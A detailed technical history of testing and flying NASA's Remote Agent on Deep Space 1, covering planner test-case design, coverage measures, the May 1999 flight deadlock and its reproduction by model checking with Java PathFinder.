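The *all-pairs* method chooses cases so that every value of each parameter occurs together with every value of every other. Nine cases are enough here. Each cell of this table is one case, and the number in it is the duration of the turn in seconds:

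| Initial attitude | Latency 1 | Latency 4 | Latency 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 30 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Asteroid | 300 | 1,200 | 30 |
| Thrust direction | 1,200 | 30 | 300 |

Each attitude appears with each latency once, and each duration appears once in every row and column. This arrangement is called a Latin square, and Nayak and colleagues use that name for the method. If the planner fails whenever it starts in the thrust direction and has to make a 1,200-second turn, the bottom left case will reveal the failure, but the seven all-values cases will not, because none of them changes two parameters at once.

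All-pairs testing can also miss a failure that requires a particular combination of three values. For example, all nine cases would pass if the planner failed only when it started in the thrust direction with a latency of 10 and a turn of 1,200 seconds, because the table combines that attitude and latency only with a turn of 300 seconds.

All-pairs testing is attractive because the number of cases grows slowly as parameters are added. For *k* parameters with *v* values each, Smith and colleagues give the number of cases as proportional to (*v*/2) log₂ *k*, so doubling the number of parameters adds only a fixed number of cases. The number of all-values cases grows in proportion to the number of parameters and eventually exceeds the number for all-pairs.

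The testers used both all-values and all-pairs cases because all-pairs failures were hard to diagnose. An all-pairs case differed from the baseline in many ways at once, and when the planner ran out of time, there was no faulty plan to examine. An all-values case changed only one parameter, so that parameter had to be responsible for any failure. The testers diagnosed the all-values failures first and assumed that a failed all-pairs case with the same parameter value had failed for the same reason. They looked further only if it still failed after the repair.

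Some combinations could never occur in operation. For example, a plan from the 12-hour mission profile would never contain thrusting. The test generator divided the allowed combinations into three groups and produced cases for each, for a total of 119 for all-values and 126 for all-pairs. The team added 22 cases to test the planner's interfaces with other software.

These figures add up to 267, but Smith and colleagues give 289 cases in their text, and Bernard and colleagues report a batch of 269. Counting the 22 interface cases twice would give 289, though the match may be a coincidence. The suite also changed from release to release.

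The team ran the suite on six releases of the software. Each round took nearly six work-weeks, although running the planner and the checker took only about half a day. The testers spent three weeks updating and debugging the test cases and tools, mostly because the planner's inputs had changed since the previous release, sometimes without notice. A case that they had updated incorrectly could produce a false failure or a false pass. Reviewing the oracles' output took another week and a half. If the planner produced no plan in fifty cases, for example, a person had to read through records of the search to find out whether the failures shared a cause.

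### What the two sets found

Smith and colleagues counted the bugs that each method had detected. The table below rearranges their figures so that each bug appears once.

| Type of bug | Found by all-values | Added by all-pairs | Found only by other means | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | 20 | 12 | 1 | 33 |
| Correctness | 37 | 5 | 9 | 51 |
| Interface | 25 | 3 | 24 | 52 |
| Engine | 22 | 5 | 30 | 57 |
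| Total | 104 | 25 | 64 | 193 |

Together, the two sets found 74 of the 84 convergence and correctness bugs (88 percent), but only 55 of the 109 interface and engine bugs (about half). The remaining bugs were found through the 22 interface tests or by chance during development.

All-pairs testing found the most additional bugs in convergence, 12 that all-values testing had missed. Smith and colleagues suggest that these failures often arise from several constraints acting together, so changing one value is less likely to trigger them. All-pairs testing found only five additional correctness bugs. The researchers infer that testing three values at a time would find even fewer new bugs, and that the best policy might be to test all small combinations and then add a few larger ones chosen by analyzing the model.

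The 88 percent is a share of the bugs found by any method, and nobody knows how many went undetected. The classification of bugs is also uncertain. Smith and colleagues attribute 57 bugs to the engine, but Bernard and colleagues put fewer than 10 percent of the planner's 233 problem reports in that category. The two groups must have defined the engine's boundaries differently.

The planner showed no faults in flight. Smith and colleagues add that the tests gave the flight managers enough confidence to approve the experiment, but no objective measure of the planner's reliability.

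### The late change from six days to two

The test cases were variations on two mission profiles the team expected to fly, one lasting 12 hours and the other six days. This gave the testers high confidence in how the planner would handle problems close to those profiles, but very little in how it would handle others. They accepted the risk because the plans for space missions are usually settled well in advance.

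In March 1999, two months before the experiment, the Deep Space 1 project changed the requirements. It was worried about thermal effects if the agent kept switching the camera off. It also wanted to limit thrusting to 12 hours, instead of about four days, to keep the probe on course for an asteroid encounter in July. The team replaced the six-day profile with a two-day one, removing five goals and moving others closer together.

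The shorter schedule had less slack, the spare time between activities. The planner could often accommodate a long turn in a six-day plan by delaying the next activity, but in a two-day plan there might be no time for a delay. The planner then had to backtrack, which could lead to thrashing.

Smith and colleagues give two conflicting accounts of the result. When describing how they chose the tests, they write that fortunately the new profile exposed no new bugs. Later in the paper, they write that the compressed schedule caused new convergence failures, which they define as one of the two ways a planner can fail.

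The other records support the later statement. Nayak and colleagues count 211 problem reports on the planner in 1998, most of them from the systematic tests, and 22 change requests in 1999, after those tests had ended. In the vast majority of the 1999 cases, the planner was working as designed but could not find a plan in time. They list the loss of slack as one cause and consider these failures particularly serious because they could easily have occurred in flight after a fault.

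Another cause was a wrong assumption about how long turns could take. The tests had used durations of up to 20 minutes, but real turns could take more than an hour. No method of combining the test values could have made up for this, because they did not include the durations that caused the trouble.

The all-pairs method also missed a bug that depended on three quantities: the time needed to start the ion engine, the time until the next navigation imaging period, and the duration of the turn from the thrust direction to the first asteroid. The developers found it by luck while integrating the software. As a simplified example, suppose that starting the engine takes 30 minutes, the turn takes 60, and imaging begins in 80. Starting up and turning take 90 minutes together, which leaves no time to thrust. If the startup took 15 minutes, or the turn 40, or imaging began in 100, the conflict would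 disappear. A test set can therefore include every pair of these values and still miss the failure, because each pair may occur only with a harmless third value.

Nayak and colleagues point out that an equation relating the three quantities would identify the difficult cases precisely. In the simplified version, these cases begin where startup time plus turning time equals the time until imaging. The test generator had no information about the domain model, so it could not target that boundary. A tester would have had to derive the equation from the model and choose values on either side of the boundary.

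### Replanning at any second of two days

By this time it was too late to build a full set of variations around the two-day profile, so the team concentrated on the one it considered most important, the time at which the agent might need a new plan. A fault could interrupt the current plan at any moment, and the planner would then have to start from that point and fit in the remaining goals. The two days contained 172,800 possible starting times, one for each second.

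The team first designed the new profile to avoid the harmful combinations of constraints it knew about, whenever replanning might occur. It then looked for boundary times, at which the structure of the plan would change. For example, if replanning starts shortly before an imaging period, the plan may have room for a turn and some pictures, but if it starts a little later, one of those activities no longer fits. Between two boundaries, the plan has the same activities in the same order and only their times shift, so one test can cover every start time in that interval.

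The testers used their knowledge of the domain model to identify 25 boundary times by hand, then ran 88 cases with starting times at, near or between them. That is one test for about every 2,000 possible starting times. Bernard and colleagues describe the reduction as more than four orders of magnitude, but it is a little over three. The cases revealed two new bugs. From the results, the team concluded that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5 percent of all starting times, a total of about 14 minutes over the two days. The team accepted this risk and prepared procedures for continuing the experiment if the planner failed.

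These 88 cases were better directed than the earlier suite because the testers derived them from the model's structure instead of picking values by intuition. However, the estimate of 0.5 percent depends on their list of boundaries being complete. If they overlooked one, an interval they treated as uniform would have contained two different kinds of plan, and they might have tested only one of them. The analysis also applied to only one version of the planner, since changing the model or the code could have moved the boundaries, so the team froze both first. Bernard and colleagues believed that the method could be automated and used throughout development.

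### The missing measure of coverage

The testers could not say how much of the planner they had tested. To measure coverage, engineers divide the possible inputs into classes that should make a program behave differently, then count how many of those classes the tests have reached. For ordinary software, they can track which parts of the code have run. That reveals little about a planner, because its engine may run the same search code on nearly every problem, while the important differences lie in the domain model. Smith and colleagues knew of no coverage measure designed for planners and had no time to develop one, so they think they probably ran more cases than necessary and still left gaps.

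They proposed three measures. The simplest would count the constraints that a set of plans exercises and the different ways it exercises each one. The plan checker already did part of this. Its outputs included "simple metrics" of the constraints exercised (NASA Tech Briefs, 2001). Such a count would show which constraints a test suite had never exercised, but a suite could exercise every constraint and still miss a failure like the one involving the ion engine, the imaging period and the turn.

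A second measure, which Smith was working on, was to look for goals that compete with one another. If two kinds of goal both use power, the tests should include one case in which several goals of the first kind exceed the supply, one in which several of the second kind do, and one in which a mixture does. Muscettola was pursuing the third measure, which was to automate the boundary-time analysis by examining the slack in a plan.

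Smith and colleagues also calculated how many cases they would need to test arbitrary sets of goals instead of variations on one profile. Allowing up to three goals of each type would require 140 parameters. With three values per parameter, all-pairs testing would need 175 cases and all-values testing 884. With five values, they would need 337 and 1,700. The all-pairs sets were small enough to run, but many of the randomly combined goals would be impossible to achieve together, so the testers would need a way to remove those cases before spending days diagnosing them.

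Later researchers developed one of the missing measures from the requirements side. Raimondi, Pecheur and Brat, in *Testing Planning Domains (without Model Checkers)*, start from flight rules and adapt a standard for critical aviation software, under which tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Their example is a rule for a Mars rover: whenever the rover is moving, its instruments must be stowed. The rule can hold for two different reasons, so a good test suite needs a plan for each, and it also needs an attempt to break the rule:

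- The rover stands still with its instruments out, so the rule holds only because the rover is not moving.
- The rover moves with its instruments stowed, so the rule holds only because they are stowed.
- The rover moves with its instruments out, which the domain model should make impossible.

Raimondi and colleagues turn each case into an additional goal and give it to the planner. The planner should find plans for the first two cases and none for the third. According to their paper, engineers at the time wrote test cases by hand for Europa 2, the planner used for the rovers Spirit and Opportunity, and had no guarantee of coverage.

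Raimondi, Pecheur and Brat (2009), in *PDVer, a Tool to Verify PDDL Planning Domains*, automated the method for a standard planning language and identified a weakness in it. If the planner finds a plan in which the rover moves with its instruments out, the domain model must contain an error. If it finds no such plan, the model may be sound, or the search may have missed one. The Remote Agent's testers had faced the same problem when the planner failed to converge. It is more misleading here because a failed search looks like the desired result.

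Work on vehicles has produced measures for particular planners. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes one that counts the path planner configurations that tests have covered, and another that counts map features. It concludes that extending such measures to other systems needs further research. For planners that learn from examples, *What Did I Learn?* (2025) proposes measuring how many kinds of road situation appear in the training data.

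Similar measures have since appeared for AI agents that carry out tasks by calling software tools. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines coverage as five fractions, the simplest of which is the share of available tools that the tests have used. If the tests call three of an agent's ten tools, the score is 0.30. A single trivial call to a tool counts as much as many varied ones, so a separate fraction accounts for the range of inputs.

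In 2000, Smith and colleagues suggested putting known faults into a planner to see which test suites detect them. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) takes the same approach with an airline-booking agent. It makes seven small changes to the agent's configuration, such as deleting a cancellation rule or removing a tool, and traces which test scenarios exercise the altered part. Some of the changes affect parts that no scenario exercises. The paper tests only one example of each kind of fault, so its results cannot show how well a suite would detect other faults of the same kinds.

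## What happened during the flight test in May 1999?

The Deep Space 1 project had reserved three weeks for the Remote Agent, beginning on May 10, to leave time for a second attempt if the first went wrong. Only one of those weeks was left when the agent took control of the probe.

### The week lost before the start

The operations team began sending the agent's program to the probe on May 6. The compressed file was 4.7 megabytes, and sending it at the available rate of about one kilobit per second would take more than ten hours. Partway through, the probe's fault protection detected a problem and put the probe into standby, according to *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* (1999), the public diary of the mission's chief engineer. A transmission from the ground had broken off just before, and on May 15 engineers were still investigating whether this was related to the fault. The agent was not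 yet running, so it cannot have given the probe a bad command, but sending its files may have contributed to the fault.

The probe was back in its normal state by the following afternoon. But going into standby had deleted a flight software change that the agent needed, and the engineers did not finish reinstalling it until May 11. Bernard and colleagues estimated that the whole recovery took about a week of work. This took time from preparations for the July asteroid encounter, so the project took back the third week of the experiment to make up the time.

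The original schedule began with a 12-hour run to build confidence. The executive would have carried out a plan prepared on the ground, taking pictures of asteroids but leaving the ion engine off. With one week left, the project agreed to skip this run and go straight to the two-day test. Bernard and colleagues call the decision strong evidence that the project already trusted the agent, but they also say it was meant to save time for the more important test, which makes it weaker evidence than they suggest. The operations team had rehearsed the full two-day scenario on a ground testbed. But skipping the run removed half a day of testing in space before the executive had to control the ion engine, and the agent's first flight started at the highest level of autonomy.

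### An unfamiliar search, then a stuck camera

At 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday, May 17, the team received a telemetry packet confirming that the scenario had started. The planner began its first plan, and the team followed the search on a graph that plotted the number of search steps and the search depth, which is roughly the number of decisions in the partial plan. As long as every decision holds, both rise together and the line climbs at 45 degrees. When the planner backtracks, the step count keeps rising but the depth does not, and a long stretch of this is a sign of thrashing.

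The team believed the planner had solved the same problem on a ground testbed the day before. In flight, its line left the diagonal much more often, and nobody could see why. Some of the team were apprehensive until the planner produced a correct plan. They later traced the difference to a file of asteroids for the navigation system to photograph. The probe's copy did not match the testbed's, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem.

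Bernard and colleagues count this as a demonstration that the planner could cope with last-minute changes to its goals. It did cope this time, but a single unplanned case is little evidence of how often it would have. They admit that the team's own discomfort was a "surprising mirror" of critics' objections to autonomy. They respond that although the combination of pictures was new, the planner's way of achieving each one was not, and that engineers can build confidence in complex behavior from confidence in its parts. The earlier bug is a reason for caution about this argument, because it depended on the combination of the engine's startup, a turn and an imaging period.

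Later that day the agent tried to turn the camera off, but readings showed it still on. It tried again several times. The executive then abandoned the plan, and the planner made a new one that allowed for the power the camera would keep using. By 8:15 that evening, when Rayman wrote the day's entry, the agent was carrying out the second plan.

The team simulated the stuck camera by feeding the agent false readings, and the agent's commands to the camera switch never went out. This also kept the agent within the project's March ruling on the camera, because the switch seemed jammed for the whole two days. The episode therefore tested diagnosis and replanning, but it could not test whether the agent's commands would have repaired a faulty switch.

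### The command that did not come

The agent turned the probe toward one asteroid after another and collected the pictures. The probe could not communicate with Earth during imaging. The agent then turned the probe in the direction needed for thrusting, prepared the ion engine and started it.

At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, May 18, about 20 hours into the run, the team saw that the agent had not commanded the engine to stop. The agent's components were still sending the regular short messages that confirmed they were running. The agent also sent a packet for each significant event, including messages between its components. From these packets, the team could tell that the executive had stopped carrying out the plan altogether, rather than aborting it or just failing to send one command. One ground display, which tracked the progress of each activity, showed the plan's status incorrectly because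 its programmers had not allowed for missing packets.

The probe was healthy and in no apparent danger, so the controllers left the agent running. Stopping it at once would have destroyed the evidence. Although the plan was blocked, the executive could still accept individual low-level commands from the ground, and the team used them to request more information about the agent's internal state. In the entry for May 19, Rayman writes that the controllers did this before trying anything that might change that state, and that some of the commands produced clues to the cause.

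The plan was stuck, so once the team had the data it wanted, there was little to gain by continuing. A command from the ground halted the experiment at 4:10 p.m., according to a JPL statement reprinted in SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999). The executive could no longer send the planned command to shut down the ion engine, but the engine shut down through a backup command that the agent had issued when it started the engine.

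Bernard and colleagues write that the team had traced the deadlock to the missing critical section by late Tuesday afternoon. Statements made at the time were more cautious. JPL referred on Wednesday to a "probable cause", and Rayman wrote that evening that the team now believed it understood the problem.

By June, JPL was giving the software more credit. It announced that the agent had "provided all the clues" to the bug, and quoted Nicola Muscettola, one of the planner's developers, as saying that it had supplied a list of possible reasons. Bernard and colleagues mention no such list in their later account, which says that people worked out the cause from telemetry and from the responses to their commands. Livingstone could not have diagnosed the deadlock in its usual way, because its models described hardware such as switches, valves and sensors, not the executive's threads. The agent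 did provide good evidence, because its developers had designed it to report much of what it was doing.

JPL also gave the length of the first run as 29 hours, from start to halt. The executive was stuck for at least the last nine of those hours, so the agent controlled the probe as intended for at most 20 hours of a test that JPL had announced would last 48.

### Flying again with the bug on board

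The team estimated that it had met about 70 percent of its objectives before the executive stopped. To cover the rest, it wrote a new six-hour scenario with a period of thrusting, three simulated faults and two plans to be carried out back to back. A short second run was already on the schedule. On Monday evening, before anything had gone wrong, Rayman had told readers to expect "a brief remote agent experiment" later in the week. But the team had to design, build and test the new scenario overnight, in about ten hours. Pandu Nayak, the deputy manager of the agent's development at Ames, said that a ground team would have needed days to produce a new plan by hand. With Remote Agent, the team only had to set new goals and leave the planning to the software.

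The programmers had also written a patch for the deadlock, and they tested it on the same testbed that night. On Wednesday they offered the project both the scenario and the patch. The project accepted the scenario but refused the patch because it considered one night of testing insufficient. At 8:30 that evening, Rayman described the second run as still under evaluation, pending an analysis of how likely the bug was to interfere, although Bernard and colleagues give the impression that the Wednesday meeting settled the matter.

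By then, refusing a fix was normal practice. Since January a board of senior team members had reviewed every proposed change to the agent, down to the lines of code affected. It turned down 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten. Nayak and colleagues explain that each fix changed a system that had already gone through several rounds of tests, and the team had less and less time to repeat them. The board often preferred to leave a known bug alone and restrict the scenario so that the bug would not occur. This was harder with a race condition, because no particular goal triggered it.

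The project therefore had to accept some risk of a second deadlock. The team judged the risk very low based on its experience on the ground, where, according to Muscettola, the program had run about 3,000 times without the bug appearing. This argument was weaker than it sounds, because the same record would have supported the same judgment on Monday morning, a day before the deadlock. The better reason for flying the old code was that a second deadlock would have done little harm, while nobody could be sure the same was true of an error in the patch. The first deadlock had left the probe safe, the team knew what to look for, and it had tested a procedure for reaching most of the remaining objectives even if the executive stopped again.

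### Friday's run and the missing message

The second run began at 7:15 a.m. on Friday, May 21, according to NASA's web page on the experiment. The team gave the agent three more simulated faults. The first was an electronics unit that stopped responding, which the agent restored with a reset. The unit was presumably an experimental power-switching module, the only device that Bernard and colleagues say the agent could reset. The second was a false sensor reading. Livingstone's models include sensor failures, so Livingstone could consider whether the device or the sensor was broken, and it correctly concluded that it was the sensor.

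The third fault was a small thruster that would not fire. Livingstone could not observe the thruster valves directly, so it had to infer the fault from the probe's drift off its intended attitude. Bernard and colleagues describe this fault in an earlier scenario, where the drift showed that one of two valves had stuck closed but not which one. Livingstone recommended a control mode that would work in either case, and the executive switched to it.

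An unplanned fault occurred when the agent began to start the ion engine. The engine carried out one of the preparatory commands, but the message confirming this never reached the agent. Without the confirmation, the agent stopped the startup sequence and went on with the rest of its plan. Its record of the engine's state was now wrong, but luckily this had no further consequences.

The team could quickly tell from the telemetry that a message had either not been sent or not arrived. Nayak and colleagues were still looking for the cause on May 28, and Bernard and colleagues later reported that nobody had determined it. They placed the loss between the flight software and the RAX Manager, the program that passed messages to the agent. The developers had known that the agent was vulnerable to lost messages. If the flight software had repeated each reading at intervals, a later copy would have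 corrected the agent's record, but the team had considered such repetition outside the scope of the experiment.

Rayman reports more plainly than Bernard and colleagues that the engine did not thrust during the new scenario. In the entry for May 23, Rayman writes that thrusting was the only planned activity that did not take place on Friday, and that it was not needed because the agent had already started the engine earlier in the week. Bernard and colleagues list thrusting as part of the scenario and report that the agent met the rest of its objectives, but do not mention that the thrusting did not take place.

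### What "100 percent" counted

Rayman, JPL and the developers all announced that the experiment had met 100 percent of its objectives. The project had required a formal list from each of the twelve technologies on board. Nayak and colleagues give 13 items for the agent:

| Component | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Planner | Generate plans on board; reject low-priority goals that cannot be met; replan after a failure; generate back-to-back plans; allow the ground to change goals |
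| Executive | Accept low-level commands; start onboard planning; execute plans from the ground and from the onboard planner; recognize and respond to a failed plan; maintain required conditions despite faults |
| Livingstone | Confirm that commands have taken effect; detect, isolate and recover from failures; accept corrections to its estimate of the spacecraft's state |

Each item on the list is an ability that the agent had to demonstrate well only once. For example, replanning after the camera fault satisfied "replan after a failure", regardless of what happened the next morning. Nothing on the list required the agent to run for a given time or to finish a plan, so an experiment could deadlock and still score full marks. The score is fair evidence that the agent could do these things in space, but it doesn't measure how reliably the agent did them.

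The execution of a plan from the ground is hard to trace in the flight test. The 12-hour run was the one designed to do this, but it never flew. Nayak and colleagues mention no such plan in describing the two scenarios that did fly.

The list also does not show that the agent failed to complete a period of ion engine thrusting as planned in either run, although thrusting was one of the two goals in its mission profile. On Monday night it started the engine but never sent the planned command to stop. On Friday it did not get as far as starting the engine.

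In *Results from the Deep Space 1 Technology Validation Mission* (1999), project engineers Rayman, Varghese and colleagues write that the agent ran "in a restricted case", controlling selected subsystems, to prepare for more ambitious experiments. They argue that even a technology that failed could give a useful result if engineers found out why. By that standard the deadlock was useful, since the team diagnosed it within a day.

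The four simulated faults are weaker evidence about the agent's ability to recover from failures, because the team chose them in advance from those that Livingstone's models covered and made the false readings consistent with them. Rayman had also said on Monday evening that the agent would have a chance to handle any unplanned failure. Two occurred that week, both in software. The agent responded safely to the lost message by leaving the engine alone, but it did not recover the thrusting it had planned. It did not respond to the deadlock.

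## How did the deadlock arise, and how was it reproduced in a weekend?

The deadlock arose in a short loop in the executive that repeated the daemon's mistake of 1997: a thread checked a counter and then went to sleep, and it could miss a signal that came in between. Havelund and colleagues printed the Lisp code of this loop, with the names removed for confidentiality. Visser, Park and Penix, in *Using Predicate Abstraction to Reduce Object-Oriented Programs for Model Checking*, printed a Java version that includes the partner thread. With the threads called A and B, it works like this:

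```
Thread A, repeated forever:
    if A's copy equals counter 1:
        sleep until event 1
    copy counter 1
    signal event 2

Thread B, repeated forever:
    signal event 1
    if B's copy equals counter 2:
        sleep until event 2
    copy counter 2
```

Signalling an event adds one to its counter and wakes any thread waiting for it, as in the daemon's code. If B signals event 1 while A is still busy, the event's counter no longer equals A's copy, so A continues without waiting.

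Suppose both counters and both copies start at 0. The table shows two orders in which the processor might run the threads.

| Step | Harmless order | Fatal order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A compares its copy (0) with counter 1 (0) and finds them equal | A compares its copy (0) with counter 1 (0) and finds them equal |
| 2 | A goes to sleep until event 1 | B signals event 1; counter 1 rises to 1, but no thread is asleep |
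| 3 | B signals event 1; counter 1 rises to 1 and A wakes | B compares its copy (0) with counter 2 (0) and finds them equal |
| 4 | B compares its copy (0) with counter 2 (0) and finds them equal | B goes to sleep until event 2 |
| 5 | B goes to sleep until event 2 | A goes to sleep until event 1 |
| 6 | A copies counter 1 and signals event 2; B wakes | Neither thread can move |

Both columns start with the same five actions, but A goes to sleep later in the fatal order. The threads deadlock whenever B signals after A's comparison and before A goes to sleep, even if A's sleep is delayed by more or fewer than three steps.

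After the steps run in the fatal order, counter 1 is 1 and A's copy is 0. A would resume if it compared them again, but it makes no comparisons while it sleeps. A later change could still have woken the 1997 daemon, but A wakes only when B signals event 1, and B will not do so again until A signals event 2.

### The repair

The remedy, which the analysts had already proposed for the daemon, is to put A's comparison and its going to sleep in one critical section so that B cannot signal between them. The critical section has to end at the moment A falls asleep, or B could never send the signal A is waiting for. Java's built-in wait operation works this way, releasing the thread's lock as the thread goes to sleep.

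In the Java version, the wait and signal operations each hold a lock while they run, but A reads the counter without one. In comments on a later copy of the program, Visser (2006) calls A's stored copy of the counter a "bad optimization" meant to avoid the overhead of waiting. Havelund and colleagues explain more convincingly that the stored copy is there to catch events that occur while the thread is busy.

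The programmers knew how to write this code safely. In *Model Checking Programs*, Visser, Havelund and colleagues report that the same pattern of test and wait occurred in several places, and that every other instance had a critical section around it. They call the missing critical section "simply an omission". A passage from the news site The New Stack, quoted in a forum discussion that Sharkey began, gives a possible reason. According to the passage, a coder working with Ron Garret, who developed the executive's language ESL, had called a lower-level Lisp function and so bypassed ESL's safety guarantees. The account is second-hand, but it would explain why only one place lacked the protection.

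### Which two threads?

Published descriptions disagree about what A and B were. Bernard and colleagues describe a race "between two EXEC threads" in the code that executed plans. The software engineering group at Ames received a hint about a "handshaking" communication between a planner process and an executive process. Visser and Havelund's article follows the hint, naming one thread "Planner" and putting the comment "Generate plan" in the middle of that thread's loop. JPL told the public only that two parts of the program were exchanging information, which fits either version.

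The evidence supports the account by Bernard and colleagues, who included developers of the agent. The faulty loop calls functions from ESL, and the group at Ames found it in the source code of the executive, the only code the group had received. The descriptions may differ because one of the two executive threads handled communication with the planner and outsiders mistook it for the planner itself, but no published account confirms this. In any case, the missing critical section was in the executive, and the planner's search for plans had no part in the fault.

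### From Friday afternoon to Sunday morning

The Automated Software Engineering group, which had carried out the 1997 analysis, heard on Tuesday, May 18 that something had broken down in the agent, and offered to help. On Friday morning, the day of the second run, the agent's team gave the group the executive's source code. The team did not say where the error was, and challenged the group to see how long formal methods would take to find it.

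That afternoon the group decided to treat the challenge as a "clean room" experiment, with no contact with the people who had debugged the agent. It wanted to find out whether its tools, some still under development, could have found the bug before the flight. Besides having the code, the group knew that the agent's team had used spacecraft data to identify the fault, and that the fault involved the handshake. It set a deadline of Monday, when the agent's team would return from JPL. The deadline would prevent anyone who knew the answer from influencing the work, and would imitate the pace of an emergency during a mission.

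The group split into two teams. The front-end team would read the code, look for the error or at least suspicious passages, and extract a self-contained portion small enough for a model checker. The back-end team would then search that portion without being told what the front-end team suspected.

The front-end team started reading the code on Friday afternoon and extracted about 700 lines, though it was not sure that they contained the fault. Lowry later said the subsystem that deadlocked had 10,000 lines, so the team had set aside at least 93 percent of the code by hand before anyone ran a tool. On Saturday afternoon the team handed over the extract and explained the code's control flow and data structures, but did not say what it suspected.

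The back-end team spent most of its time trying to understand the code. By Sunday morning it had a fairly abstract Java model. The team ran the model through its tool, Java PathFinder, and SPIN reported a deadlock, the same one that had occurred in flight five days earlier.

Havelund and colleagues say that reducing the suspicious code to a small model took about two hours. Modeling in 1997 had taken some 12 person-weeks, but the two jobs were different, because the weekend model covered little more than two threads and the events they exchanged.

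### Java PathFinder as a translator

The group had built Java PathFinder because producing the 1997 model had been laborious. The tool's first version translated a Java program into PROMELA, SPIN's modeling language, and SPIN searched the translation. The translator was 6,000 lines of Lisp and took eight months to develop. It handled a substantial part of Java, including threads, locks, exceptions and objects created at run time. SPIN looked for deadlocks by default, and users could write assertions into the Java program for it to check. The group had applied the tool to a 1,500-line game server and to two NASA communication protocols, one for transferring files to and from satellites and one for the space shuttle's ground control.

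Because the executive was written in Lisp, the back-end team still had to translate the suspicious part by hand, into Java, before they could use JPF. Havelund and colleagues concede that this "goes against JPF's intended purpose". They had developed the tool for Java because they doubted that Lisp had a future at NASA. Translating into Java was easier than translating into PROMELA would have been, because Java has threads and objects much like those of the original program.

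Translation also had limits for programs written in Java. Every feature a program used needed a counterpart in PROMELA, which lacks floating-point numbers, for example. The translator also needed the source code, which is often unavailable for software libraries. Visser and colleagues give these as the reasons for a second version of Java PathFinder that runs compiled Java programs directly.

The flight code and the published Java program both contain the fault in A's loop. The Java program also leaves B's comparison and sleep unprotected, so the threads can deadlock the other way round if A signals event 2 just after B has compared its copy with counter 2. If B's wait was among those that the executive's programmers had protected, this second deadlock could occur in the Java program but not on the spacecraft.

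### A counter with only three values

The back-end team also bounded the counters, which could rise without limit in the Lisp program. In the model, each one counted modulo 3, going 0, 1, 2 and then back to 0.

SPIN stops following a path only when it reaches a state it has already stored, with every variable at the same value. Each harmless exchange between A and B raises both counters, so with unlimited counters no state ever recurs. SPIN can therefore use up all its memory on one endless path of harmless exchanges without reaching the switch that causes the deadlock. When Visser, Park and Penix later ran the program with unlimited counters, their model checkers ran out of memory without producing a result.

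Counting modulo 3 makes the number of states finite, but it can also change what the program does. Suppose A copies the counter when it is 1, and the counter then rises three times before A's next comparison. The counter is back at 1, so A goes to sleep. In the original program the counter would be at 4 and A would continue, so the model would contain a deadlock that isn't in the program.

This cannot happen between A and B, because each must hear from the other before it can signal again. The counter is therefore at most one ahead of the copy when a thread compares them, so three values are more than enough. But the back-end team did not prove this, and Havelund and colleagues describe the step as an informal abstraction.

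The same shortcut is less safe elsewhere. Visser and colleagues tried it on DEOS, an operating system that Honeywell developed for aircraft. DEOS numbered its scheduling periods, and each thread kept the number of the last period in which it had run. The researchers first reduced the period number to two values, 0 and 1. This worked as long as every thread ran in every period, which was true of the part of DEOS they were checking. In the full system, however, a thread could wait for any length of time. If a thread ran in period 0 and missed period 1, the number would return to 0 in the next period, and DEOS would treat the thread as having already used its time in that period.

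### Replacing the numbers with a true-or-false statement

*Predicate abstraction* can remove the counters in a way that a program can check. It replaces a variable with one or more predicates, which are statements about the variable that are either true or false. A and B only test whether a copy equals its counter, so a single predicate E, "the copy equals the counter", can replace both numbers.

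The tool the group built after the weekend rewrites a Java program in terms of such predicates. It turns the comparison into a test of E, and copying the counter into "make E true". Adding one to the counter is harder to translate. If E was true, it becomes false, because the copy and the counter are no longer equal. If E was false, its new value depends on numbers that the abstract program no longer has. For example, raising the counter from 4 to 5 leaves E false if the copy is 3, but makes it true if the copy is 5.

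When the tool cannot determine which outcome is right, the model checker tries both. With E alone, this produces a false deadlock. A signal may make E true when it should be false. A thread can then go to sleep even though it has a new event to handle, and soon both threads are waiting.

The user can prevent this by noticing that a copy never exceeds its counter, because the thread takes the copy from the counter and the counter only rises. The user adds this as a second predicate:

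copy ≤ counter

It follows that copy < counter + 1, so raising the counter always makes E false, and the tool no longer has to allow for the other outcome. The tool works out such consequences by calling the Stanford Validity Checker, a program that determines whether a logical formula always holds. The tool keeps a separate value of each predicate for every pair of a thread and an event, because a program may create several threads and events while it runs.

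With both predicates, the second version of Java PathFinder found the deadlock 184 steps from the start of the program. This abstraction is better justified than counting modulo 3, because the tool over-approximates the Java program. The abstraction may cause false alarms, as E alone did, but it does not leave out any real deadlock.

The user still has to choose the predicates, and Havelund and colleagues warn that a poor choice yields a program too rough to be useful. The tool also started from the Java version, which nobody had proved to behave like the Lisp program on the spacecraft, so the automatic check covered only the second of the two translations.

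### How much of this was model checking?

Havelund and colleagues report that the group first identified a possible source of the error by reading the code. Some of them noticed it because it resembled the error that SPIN had found in 1997, and three of the paper's seven authors had carried out that analysis. Because they were focusing on one fragment, they found it fairly easy to build a small model. "The suspicion was only a suspicion", they write, and Java PathFinder then demonstrated the error. They take this as evidence that a model checker is useful for answering "focused queries".

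The separation between the teams was incomplete. Nobody told the back-end team where to look, but members of both teams recognized the pattern from 1997, and Havelund and colleagues say this greatly helped narrow the work down to one potential problem. The model checker therefore examined a model that people had built around a particular suspected error, rather than searching 700 lines of unfamiliar code for an unknown one.

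The agent's team had independently reached the same diagnosis from telemetry on Tuesday, which makes it less likely that the model showed the fault only because its builders put it there. SPIN still contributed by producing a complete sequence of steps that ended in deadlock, since a race that looks possible in the code may be ruled out by what each thread has to do first.

The weekend could not settle whether the group's methods could have found the bug before the flight, which was the question the group had set itself. By Friday the group knew that the executive contained a serious fault and that it involved a handshake. Anyone checking the executive before May 18 would have had neither clue and would have had to choose which of its many waits to model. The only advantage the group already had before the flight was its memory of the 1997 error. Somebody could have used that memory then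 to search the executive for other places where a thread tested a counter and went to sleep.

Havelund and colleagues conclude that model checking can locate errors that are very hard to find by testing. The 1997 analysis is stronger evidence for this than the weekend reproduction, because SPIN found the daemon's error without anyone having pointed to it. Visser and colleagues later added that a race detector, which looks for data that threads share without a common lock, could have flagged A's unprotected read of the counter automatically. A programmer would still have had to work out that this led to a deadlock.

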